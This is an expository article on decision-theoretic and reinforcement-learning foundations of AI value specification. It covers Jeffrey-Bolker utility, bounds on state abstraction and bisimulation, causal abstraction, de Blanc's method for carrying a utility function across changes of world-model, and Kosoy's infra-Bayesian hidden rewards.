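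Jeffrey's theory does better here because it has no list of final outcomes. It can assign a desirability of 2 to "Jones gets the convertible," 3 to getting it with the holiday, and 1 to getting it without. If Jones instead divides the proposition by whether there will be a financial emergency, the parts must again average 2. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this independence from the choice of partition among the framework's advantages. Another advantage is that Jeffrey's agent never has to rank acts it thinks impossible. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

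### What Jeffrey's theory gives up

Savage needs those strange acts because preferences among them determine the probabilities. Without them, as Bolker proved, two agents can have the same preferences but different probabilities and desirabilities. For example, one agent might give a good harvest and a bad harvest probabilities of 1/2 each and desirabilities of 1 and −1, while another gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 and desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. The probability-weighted average desirability is 0 for both agents. We can extend the match to every other proposition by multiplying the first agent's probability for it by 1 + U/2 and dividing its desirability U by the same amount, provided that U always stays safely above −2. The two agents then rank all propositions identically, although the second thinks a good harvest is more likely than the first does.

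Jeffrey's theory avoids Savage's wrong answer, but an observer couldn't use it to work out that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 1/2. The probabilities can be made unique, for example by letting desirabilities grow without limit in both directions, or by treating the agent's judgements about which of two events is likelier as separate data. The ambiguity matters most to someone trying to infer an agent's values from its choices. An agent that already has its own probabilities, like the one with the diamonds, can use those.

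A better-known difficulty concerns action. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin each choose to be nice or nasty. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you think so alike that your choices have a 90% chance of matching, then "I act nice" has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Most people conclude that a self-interested player should be nasty.

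Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to Jeffrey's theory as an account of what to do, but not as an account of what is good. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nice. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* draws a similar distinction, treating Jeffrey-Bolker as a framework for beliefs and values that is compatible with more than one rule for choosing. An agent could therefore value propositions and still choose its actions by their causal effects, if it also had a model of what causes what.

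### Kosoy's objections and Demski's replies

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, agrees with Demski that ontology is a real problem and that preferences are more naturally stated in high-level terms, such as human welfare, than in terms of quantum fields. But Kosoy thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change the desirability of those propositions, then prove something useful about the result.

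Demski's hopes depend on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. In a simulated market, programs trade shares in claims, and the prices, which must not be too easy to exploit, serve as probabilities. Demski proposes adding shares in utility, whose price would be the agent's current estimate of how good things are. Rewards or human judgements could provide feedback. Even if the shares never paid out, they would still have a price, as collector's items do, and trading would make the estimates increasingly coherent.

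This at least outlines an update rule. But if the shares never pay out, coherence is the only constraint, and both (10, 10) and (10.1, 0.1) are coherent. The market also needs a language for its claims from the start, so Kosoy's complaint about the missing language still applies.

Kosoy also doubts that propositions make difficult utility functions any easier to compute. Demski's calculation works because the agent has a convenient probability distribution over the days. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random at the start, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate what happens on any given day by running the program. But the probability that the button ever goes down is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The desirability of the situation is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable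 too. The framework therefore allows an agent to have computable desirabilities without a computable utility function, but doesn't guarantee them. Kosoy isn't convinced that we need uncomputable utility functions, given how little anyone understands about agents with computable ones.

Demski replies that excluding discontinuous preferences might exclude some human ones. If no plan is optimal, the agent could aim to limit how much it loses through its mistakes. Demski also concedes that logical induction doesn't always prevent procrastination. When delay brings some benefit, an agent might put off pushing the button forever while always coherently believing that it will eventually push it.

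When a reader asked why computability mattered to the argument, Demski admitted setting up a false dichotomy for the sake of illustration. One can reject the assumption that utility is computable and still define it over worlds, or assign values to propositions and still have a computable utility function. Demski still considers the propositional framework more general, because anyone with probabilities and utilities over worlds can convert them into desirabilities by averaging, while the reverse conversion may not produce anything computable.

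Kosoy thinks none of this requires giving up utility functions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps them, and Kosoy also suggests a simpler picture in which the utility function stays in a high-level ontology that contains, say, people. The agent then learns microscopic physics as a more detailed account of how those high-level things behave. Demski doubts that human values stay within any one such ontology. Someone might see the world partly as a classical economist does and partly as a hippie does, and the two views mostly concern different things. Combining what each values would take philosophical work that might never produce a final list of things to value. Kosoy answers that an ideal agent doesn't need to reconcile economists with hippies. In Kosoy's view, human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and we have to study people to learn how they change because we can't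 derive this from a mathematical principle of rationality.

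## How much detail can an abstraction drop before it loses what is valued?

An agent has to leave out most of the world's detail when it plans, whatever it values. The condition U(w) = u(f(w)) determines which states it can merge without losing utility, but only if the agent cares about a single moment. Suppose two rooms are equally warm today, but one room's boiler has a full tank of oil and the other's is about to run out. An agent that merges the rooms loses nothing today, but it won't know when to order oil.

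Researchers in reinforcement learning study this problem with a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. In each state, each action earns a reward and leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + ..., or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

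The value of an action is the expected discounted total from taking it now and following some policy afterwards. If the agent acts optimally afterwards, this is the optimal action value Q*. Writing R for the reward and P for the probability of each next state,

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions a′. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

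### From the whole model to the best action

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted earlier proposals for merging states by type and arranged the five types in a hierarchy. The table lists them from strictest to least strict, and each type can merge at least as many states as the one above it.

| What merged states must share | What the agent may lack if the goal changes |
|---|---|
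| Rewards, and probabilities of reaching each coarse state, for every action | Details that had no effect on the old rewards |
| The value of every action under every policy | The outcomes behind a value, such as whether 0.5 was certain or the average of 0 and 1 |
| The optimal value of every action | Also, the results of choices that the old optimal policy avoided |
| The best action and its value | Also, the values of the other actions, one of which may now be best |
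| The best action only | Also, how good each state is |

The first four types guarantee that the best plan in the coarse model is also optimal in the detailed one. The last type, which keeps only the best action in each state, does not, even if the goal stays the same. Suppose a corridor has doors to a warm room and a cold room, and the best action in either room is to stay there. This abstraction can merge the rooms, and both doors then lead to the same state in the coarse model.

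Walsh, Li and Littman compare the last three types in a small grid world in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. A state consists of the agent's X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the counter for a penalty of 1, or change the colour for a penalty of 1 plus the colour's number. Under the best policy, the agent only moves. Preserving all the optimal action values requires X, Y and the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X. If the colour and the counter each have ten possible values, dropping the counter leaves a tenth of the states, and dropping the colour as well leaves a hundredth.

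### Bisimulation

The strictest type in the table is a bisimulation. It matches two states if every action earns the same expected reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of matched states. To find the coarsest bisimulation, we can group states by their rewards, split any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeat until nothing splits. The two warm rooms start in the same group, but running the boiler keeps one warm and soon leaves the other cold, so a later round separates them. De Blanc's procedure for moving a utility function between world-models uses an approximate matching of this kind.

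*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two conditions to agents that see only part of their environment. These agents merge histories of observations and actions instead of states. They still need the condition on rewards to rule out useless abstractions such as Zhu's constant encoder.

If we replace the condition on rewards with one on observations, the abstraction may lose what the agent values. Suppose an agent cares only about whether a distant village gets a well. It can donate to charity A, which will dig the well, or to charity B, which won't. Both charities send identical receipts, and the agent will never hear anything more. After the donation, the world is in one of two states:

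| State | Everything the agent will observe | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Well | A receipt, then nothing | 1 |
| No well | A receipt, then nothing | 0 |

No later action leads to different observations in the two states, so a bisimulation over observations merges them. Both donations then lead to the same coarse state, and the agent has no reason to prefer charity A. If the agent could visit the village, the states would stay separate even if it never went, because a bisimulation has to match states under every available action.

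Requiring equal rewards would also separate the states if the reward depended on the well. But an agent that learns its rewards from experience would never receive evidence about that reward. Its model would need to contain the well as a latent variable, and its utility function would need to refer to that variable.

Two states rarely match exactly, so researchers also measure how far apart they are. The bisimulation metric defines the distance between states s and t as

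d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of [|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · D(s, t, a)].

Here D is the average distance between the states that follow s and those that follow t, using the pairing that makes this average as small as possible. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and another gives 0.4, whatever the agent does, and γ is 0.9. The distance satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so it is 1. The values of the two states are 5 and 4, which also differ by 1. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reviews the general result that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than their distance, and extends the metric to states in different decision processes.

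States with equal values can still be far apart. Suppose one state leads to a single payment of 0.5, and another leads to a payment of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If γ is 0.9, both states have a value of 0.45, but the distance between them is 0.45 because their possible outcomes differ. An agent that keeps them separate can revise its estimates if it later decides that the larger payment is worth less than it thought.

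In practice, a neural network learns representations of states so that the distances between them approximate the metric. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one such method, DBC, makes agents less sensitive to visual distractions, but that its representations can collapse together or grow without limit. Many methods compare states only under the agent's current policy. If an agent chooses between two buttons with equal probability, a state where the left button gives a reward and one where the right button does may have the same average reward, so these methods may treat them as alike. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a revised metric, based on state-action pairs, that can separate cases the usual policy-based metric can't.

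The guarantees for these networks are conditional. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) bounds the error in the values an agent learns from images, assuming the network's distances are already close to the true ones.

### The cost of merging nearly equal states

How much can an agent lose by merging states that are only nearly equivalent? Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, answer this for states whose optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. The agent finds the best policy in the coarse model and follows it in the detailed one. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most

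2ε/(1 − γ)².

The proof has three parts. Merging states introduces an error of up to ε at each step of the coarse model's calculation, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overestimate the value of the action it chooses by this much and underestimate the value of the best action by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value from a single choice. It may make such a mistake every time it acts, so the discounted total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

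If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the bound on the loss is 2, out of a possible total of 10. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 200, but the possible total is only 100, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most a fifth of the possible total at γ = 0.99, ε would have to be 0.001. The more weight an agent gives the distant future, the more precisely its abstraction has to preserve the action values.

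The bound is worse for approximate bisimulations. If merged states' rewards, and their probabilities of reaching each coarse state, differ by at most ε, Abel and colleagues' bound is 2ε[1 + γ(N − 1)]/(1 − γ)³, where N is the number of detailed states. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,800, although the maximum possible loss is 10. *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (2020) bounds the error in the action values, and its bound doesn't grow with the number of states. With the same γ and errors of 0.01 in both rewards and transitions, that bound is 0.55.

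These are worst cases, and the loss is often much smaller. Abel and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks with γ = 0.95. In one task, an agent on a grid 4 cells wide and 10 high earned rewards by reaching the top. Merging each row into a single state reduced 40 states to 10 without loss. In another, a taxi had to collect passengers and take them to their destinations. At ε = 0.02, the bound allowed a loss of 16 out of 20, but the agent lost nothing. Its performance fell sharply once ε passed about 0.025. Abel and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to the task having a single goal, since the taxi earns nothing once it lacks the information to finish. In a random environment with many nearly optimal policies, performance declined gradually.

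But losses near the worst case can occur. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) constructs an example for a closely related method that assigns one estimated cost to each group of merged states. In a simplified version with γ = 0.9, an agent in room 2 can either move to room 1 at no cost or stay at some cost. Room 1 has no cost, but the abstraction merges it with many rooms that impose a cost of 0.02 once and then send the agent to room 1. In the coarse model, the agent seems to incur that cost at every step, for a total of 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The abstraction also merges room 2 with rooms that give a reward of 0.02 once, so that group seems to offer a total reward of 0.2.

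The agent will therefore give up as much as 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.36 in reward at every step to stay in room 2. It can lose up to 3.6 in total by merging rooms whose true values differ by only 0.02. Van Roy shows that weighting the merged states by how often the agent visits them improves the bound by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ). In the example, the agent spends nearly all its time in rooms 1 and 2, so the other rooms would barely affect its estimates. But the weights and the policy depend on each other, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find a consistent solution across a broad class of problems.

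### When a coarse variable is something an agent can act on

So far, the coarse and detailed models have had the same actions, but we often describe actions coarsely too, as when a doctor aims to "lower cholesterol". *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses this example to show how a coarse variable can fail. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that diets raising it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is thought to be harmful, and HDL, which is thought to be protective. Two diets could raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" has no single effect on heart disease.

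An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it. Rubenstein and colleagues use one map, τ, from detailed states to coarse ones, and another, ω, from detailed interventions to coarse ones. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P(detailed outcomes | i)) = P(coarse outcomes | ω(i)).

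We can predict the result of an action by applying it in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome, or by applying it in the coarse model. For a heated gas, we could calculate the new motion of every molecule and then work out the temperature and pressure, or we could use the gas laws directly. The coarse model is reliable for such actions if the two calculations agree. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a related prerequisite: setting the system to any of the detailed states behind one coarse label must have the same effect on the outcome, which is not true of total cholesterol.

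Whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. If every available diet raised LDL and HDL in the same proportion, total cholesterol would reliably predict the effects of diets. A new drug that raised only HDL would make it unreliable. So an abstraction can fail because an agent gains new abilities, even if the agent's model of the world was correct.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that the definition of exact transformations is too permissive. Two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible outcome and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. The paper therefore proposes a series of stricter definitions. These require the match to hold for any probabilities of background conditions, every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state, and τ to determine how interventions translate.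 In the strictest definition, each coarse variable summarises its own separate set of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats the requirement that every coarse state correspond to a detailed one as essential to any kind of abstraction.

One of their examples is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where everyone in a group responds to advertisements in the same way. A model that records only the number of votes in each group correctly predicts the effects of the advertisements. But it can't represent an intervention on one person's vote, because setting that vote doesn't determine the group's total. A campaign that buys advertisements can use this model, but someone who bribes individual voters needs one that records each person's vote.

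A coarse model can still be useful when the states it merges behave differently. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) notes that such a model may answer one causal question correctly and another incorrectly. The paper gives an algorithm for building a coarse model that is consistent for every coarse-level question. In that model, an intervention on a coarse variable may correspond to a random choice among detailed interventions. For example, the model could give the effect of raising total cholesterol through some mix of diets, but it wouldn't help a patient choose between those diets.

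*Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an exact causal abstraction may lead an agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose treatment A always leads to a partial recovery, while treatment B leads to a full recovery half the time and no recovery otherwise. A detailed model and a coarse model both have these probabilities right and rank the outcomes in the same order. But the detailed model assigns no, partial and full recovery values of 0, 1 and 3, while the coarse model assigns them 0, 2 and 3. Treatment B therefore has the higher expected value in the detailed model (1.5 versus 1), but treatment A does in the coarse one (2 versus 1.5).

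Zennaro and colleagues therefore measure two errors. The interventional error e is the largest mismatch between acting then abstracting and abstracting then acting, and the reward discrepancy s is the largest distortion of the rewards. An action's expected reward in the detailed model differs from that of its coarse counterpart by at most e + s. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use this bound to search for good actions more efficiently. They prove that the coarse counterpart of the best action in the detailed model has an expected reward at most 2(e + s) below that of the best coarse action. If e is 0.02 and s is 0.01, an agent can discard every coarse action whose expected reward is more than 0.06 below the best and study only the others in detail.

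Dyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated epidemic in which the agent had to choose one region to lock down. The agent ran 20 trials in a coarse model that took less compute and grouped regions into large communities, then 100 in the detailed model. When it discarded communities strictly enough, it did better than an agent that used only the detailed model. The case was favourable because the best region belonged to the community that looked best in the coarse model. The method's guarantee also depends on knowing e and s, which may not be possible in practice.

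### When the utility function needs correcting

The coarsest abstractions save the most work because they keep only what matters for one set of rewards, which becomes a problem if those rewards were wrong. Suppose the designers of Walsh and colleagues' grid world discover a sign error, so that changing the colour should earn points instead of losing them. An agent that kept X, Y and the colour in its model can put in the new rewards and plan again, but an agent that kept only X and Y can't tell how many points a change of colour would earn. If the error concerned the counter, neither agent would have the information it needed, and even a bisimulation for the original rewards could have dropped the counter.

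No abstraction that merges states can accommodate every possible correction to the agent's values, because for any two states, some utility function distinguishes them. The designers therefore have to decide which corrections to prepare for. Walsh and colleagues suggest solving a sample of related tasks and keeping every variable that matters in at least one of them. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees over a distribution of tasks. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) deals with changes in the background conditions of a causal model, not changes in what the agent values.

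Preparing for more tasks means keeping more variables, which makes planning harder. Walsh and colleagues also warn that the variables they keep may not be enough if the sample is small or the new task is unusual, as it would be if the designers made a mistake nobody anticipated. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents don't depend on a list of tasks, because they are defined only by how parts of the world are related. But a variable chosen without reference to the utility function may also leave out something the agent values.

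## How can a utility function be carried from an old world-model to a new one?

Any abstraction belongs to a world-model, which the agent may later replace. Suppose a robot believes a corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the second, then learns that there are five. Its utility function is a list of four numbers, but the robot now needs a list of five. De Blanc proposed a way to calculate the new list from the structure of the two models.

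### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ has one column per current state, which gives the probability of each next state. A sensor matrix A has one column per state, which gives the probability of each reading in that state.

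Let the subscript 0 mark the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it:

(U∘φ)(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state),

where the sum is over old states. The map runs from new to old because the agent already has utilities for the old states and only needs to look them up.

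The map φ has to meet three requirements. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their states preserves all the probabilities, φ should be such a matching. And if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. This last requirement matters most, because de Blanc expects both models to resemble the reality they describe, and therefore to resemble each other.

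A perfect matching works in both directions, so the method also looks for a second map, from old states to new ones, called φ⁻¹ even though it may not exactly undo φ. Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other, which is an approximate form of bisimulation. For example, to predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This calculation, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should come close to T₁ˣ. Similarly, translating a new state into the old model and reading off the old sensor probabilities gives A₀φ, which should come close to A₁.

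The method measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, added up over the columns, and chooses the two maps to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

In each term, the matrix before the bars counts as the truth and the one after them as the approximation. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version above follows the paper's text instead.) To find the maps, a hill-climbing program starts from random values and makes small changes that lower the total until no small change lowers it.

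### The corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc tested the method on the corridor. The robot can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it pushes against an end. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. The program found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
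|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that wanted to stand at the right end of the old corridor now wants to stand at the right end of the new one. This agrees with de Blanc's judgement. The only other goal he thought remotely plausible was to stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than expected.

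The new middle cell has no counterpart in the old corridor, but the robot enters it whenever it steps right from cell 2. The divergence is infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to something that happens, so φ⁻¹ has to send at least one old cell partly to the middle cell. φ sends the middle cell about equally to its two nearest equivalents in the old corridor.

As a result, a robot whose goal was the old second cell now gives the middle cell about half the value of cell 2. The robot can stand still only at the ends of the corridor, so the best it could do in the old model was to alternate between cells 1 and 2 or between cells 2 and 3. It was indifferent between these options because both put it in cell 2 half the time. With the translated utilities, it clearly prefers alternating between cells 2 and 3, which gives an average utility of 0.75 per step, compared with 0.5 for cells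 1 and 2.

The robot may know that it is in the middle cell, so the 0.503 need not express uncertainty about its location. The robot doesn't know why the designer chose the old second cell as the goal. The designer might have chosen it because it was one step from the left end, or because it was two steps from the right end. These descriptions pick out the same cell in a four-cell corridor, but in a five-cell corridor they pick out cells 2 and 3 respectively. The translated utility function fully satisfies neither description, and no one could tell from the matrices which one the designer meant.

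De Blanc also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This holds for the old cells, which all return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but less well for the new middle cell, which does so only 28% of the time. The losses would matter to an agent that switched models repeatedly. If the robot adopted the five-cell model and later went back to the four-cell one, the same maps would turn its original utilities of (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.851, 0.142, 0).

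One way to avoid this drift is to translate from the original utility function every time. De Blanc expects programmers to do something similar in practice. Before switching the agent on, they would specify a family of possible models, write the utility function for one of them, and have it translated into all the others.

### What structure alone can't settle

Suppose an agent can stay in its current room or move to another, and the two rooms look the same to its sensors. It assigns utility 1 to being in the first room and 0 to being in the second. It then adopts a new physical theory that still has two rooms with the same structure. One perfect matching pairs each room with itself, and another swaps them. Both reduce every term of the objective to zero, but the first gives utilities of (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1). The optimization's random starting values would decide which room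 the agent went on to value. Averaging the two maps would give both rooms a utility of 0.5, leaving the agent indifferent between them.

Any difference between the rooms in the models would break the tie, such as a hallway where the action "take the left door" always leads to the first room. A large model is likely to contain many such differences, so exact symmetries may be rare. But two maps could still have nearly equal scores and disagree about which room is valuable. Because the search for φ doesn't use the utility function, the method would choose between them on grounds unrelated to the agent's values. In a model with a million states, a slightly better match across the states nobody cares about could outweigh a bad match for the one that matters.

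The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change. If the robot gets a new camera, the rows of A₀ and A₁ stand for different readings, so comparing them is meaningless. De Blanc lists this among the open problems, along with models that use time steps of different lengths and models with continuous states. He also says the method isn't tractable for large models. A model with 30 true-or-false variables has about a billion states, so a map between two such models has more than 10¹⁸ entries.

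In an online discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the method uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical, and whether this could make an agent behave erratically as its ontology changed. The paper doesn't justify the choice. The direction of the divergence makes some sense, since it heavily penalises a translation that rules out something the model predicts, but other measures might give different utilities for the middle cell.

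Another reader thought that looking for an algorithm at all was "doomed or at least highly premature", because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. The two-room example partly supports this view, since no algorithm can recover a distinction from information that doesn't contain it. But it doesn't show that an algorithm with more information would fail, because a designer who could say "the room where you started" would have solved the problem.

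### Would the agent ever leave its old ontology?

So far, something has replaced the robot's model, but an agent that follows Bayes' rule doesn't replace its models. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis on a fixed list, and evidence only moves probability among them. If every hypothesis uses the same ontology as the utility function, no evidence can take the agent outside that ontology. On this view, the agent never has an ontological crisis and only becomes more and more confused.

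The corridor shows what the confusion would look like. Suppose that all the robot's hypotheses describe a corridor with four cells, in which each move fails with some fixed probability. In the real, five-cell corridor, it always takes four moves to get from one end to the other. A four-cell corridor takes three, so the robot concludes that one move in four fails. Even under this best-fitting hypothesis, the probability of the readings it gets on each crossing is only

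2 × 1/4 × (3/4)³ ≈ 0.21,

because either the second or the third move must fail and the other three must succeed. It should see ten such crossings in a row about once in six million attempts, but it sees them every time.

How much this matters depends on the goal. If the robot's goal is to be at the right end, it will do well enough, because its sensor detects when it has arrived. If its goal is to be in the second cell, it will make mistakes. After two steps from the left end, it will assign a 1/4 chance to still being in the second cell, although it has certainly moved on.

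A robot with a richer list of hypotheses might find one that fits its observations perfectly, such as a hidden mechanism that cancels one step in every crossing. Similarly, AIXI-atomic explained quantum experiments by positing a giant computer made of classical atoms. It could then predict what its webcam would show, but it no longer valued anything on Earth.

So the objection is correct about agents of this kind, but the designer still has a problem. The agents' utility functions always remain defined, but they lose their connection to what the designer wanted, and the agents have no reason to repair it.

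The objection also applies less well to agents that can't list every hypothesis in advance. A Bayesian agent has already distributed all its probability among the theories it has thought of, so it has none left for a new one. When a new theory appears, the agent or its developers must do something other than apply Bayes' rule, and they then need utilities for the theory's states. De Blanc suggests that it might be better to treat uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about the state of the world together. The programmer could specify a single large model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

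### A fixed ontology with room for new theories

Vanessa Kosoy keeps the ontology of the utility function fixed and makes it vague enough to fit many theories. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes this approach most fully, under the heading "hidden rewards". The designer writes a loose model of the world, called the ontological model, and defines the reward over its states. For each action, the loose model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, any of which could be the true one, whereas an ordinary model gives only one distribution.

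Every hypothesis the agent considers is a refinement of the loose model. It can have its own, much more detailed states, with exact probabilities for how they change. But it must also include a map ι from its states to those of the loose model, and its predictions must agree with the loose model when we view them through this map. In particular, if s is a detailed state and a is an action,

the distribution of ι(next state), given s and a, must be in the set the loose model allows for ι(s) and a.

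The agent reads its reward through the same map:

reward(s) = r(ι(s)).

In the corridor, the loose model could have four regions: the left end, the place next to it, everywhere "further along" before the right end, and the right end. A step to the right from "further along" leads either to "further along" or to the right end, and the model leaves the probabilities open. The four-cell corridor refines this model with one cell "further along", the five-cell corridor with two, and a hundred-cell corridor with 97. If the reward is 1 for being next to the left end, the utilities in the five-cell corridor are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The robot doesn't need to translate anything when it discovers the fifth cell, and no cell has half the value.

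In the loose model, the designer achieves this by deciding beforehand what mattered about the second cell. De Blanc's method is meant to avoid that decision, and the half-valued cell is the resulting drawback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) uses a related map between two agents, a linear translation of a model's features into a person's.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also considers the shortcut of converting the utility function into one over observations, by assigning each possible observation its expected utility. Suppose a sealed box is equally likely to be full of paperclips, worth 1, or empty, worth 0, and no observation will ever reveal which. The converted function gives 0.5 in both cases. A proof that the agent achieves 0.5 would then be true on average across possible universes but guarantee nothing about the agent's actual universe. Kosoy therefore wants a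 theory that refers directly to the hidden states.

The sets of probabilities come from infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. Kosoy explains in episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022) that the theory deals with agents that can't assume their hypotheses include the actual environment. When such an agent has a set of distributions and no way to choose among them, it judges each action by the worst expected result across the set. Kosoy's hypotheses can be such sets or ordinary probabilistic models.

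Under this approach, the agent never leaves its ontology, and the aim is to prevent the confusion. This works as long as the real world is a refinement of the loose model. But the corridor might turn out to be a ring, where a step right from the "right end" takes the robot back to the left end. If the loose model requires the robot to stay put there, every hypothesis is wrong and the robot is confused again. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* recognises this problem and asks why the real world should agree with an ontology that is only an arbitrary feature of what the agent values.

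Kosoy's answer is to look for "undogmatic" ontologies, which are compatible with every pattern of observations. The agent must also be able to learn which hypothesis is true, and the reward must not reduce to a function of the agent's observations, since the purpose was to value something else. When Kosoy wrote the agenda, examples that met all these conditions were tricky to find, and it was unclear whether any could have finitely many states. A later note in the text reports a way to construct many examples, including finite ones.

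The two identical rooms are a problem here too. If the loose model contains both rooms, two hypotheses can predict the same observations and differ only in whether their maps send the agent's current room to the valued room or the worthless one. The designer can rule out one of the maps by specifying which room the agent starts in. Without that specification, no evidence will ever favour either hypothesis, and an agent that gives them equal prior probabilities will always be indifferent between the rooms.

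This is one reason it is harder to prove that an agent can learn to do well when its rewards are hidden. Kosoy's earlier *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* provides such a guarantee but offers no simple, natural way to specify a reward. Hidden rewards are easy to specify, and Kosoy hopes to find out when one kind of reward can be converted into the other. Planning is at least efficient in the special case where the agent's past actions and observations determine the detailed state.

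### Moving the values to computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel had already described a more serious problem with maps like ι. The agent is supposed to prefer simple hypotheses, but each hypothesis now includes a description of how to find the valued things in its physics. With that description included, a strange law of nature that mentions those things adds little complexity. Their example is a law by which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles if all the paperclips are red.

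Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to define a paperclip in terms of particles. An agent with a simplicity prior would normally reduce the probability of a physical law that depends on paperclips by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But if every hypothesis already contains the definition, the law can refer to it and might add only 20 bits. Its probability would then fall by a factor of only about a million, so the agent would take seriously the idea that physics depends on what it values.

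Their alternative is to define utility over the computations that the universe runs. Each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms, but it must also describe how the physical world depends on the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform converts such a hypothesis into beliefs about which computations are running. The agent applies it to each hypothesis separately, discards the physical states, and averages the results. Without the physical states, all the hypotheses have the same domain, so a single utility function applies to all of them.

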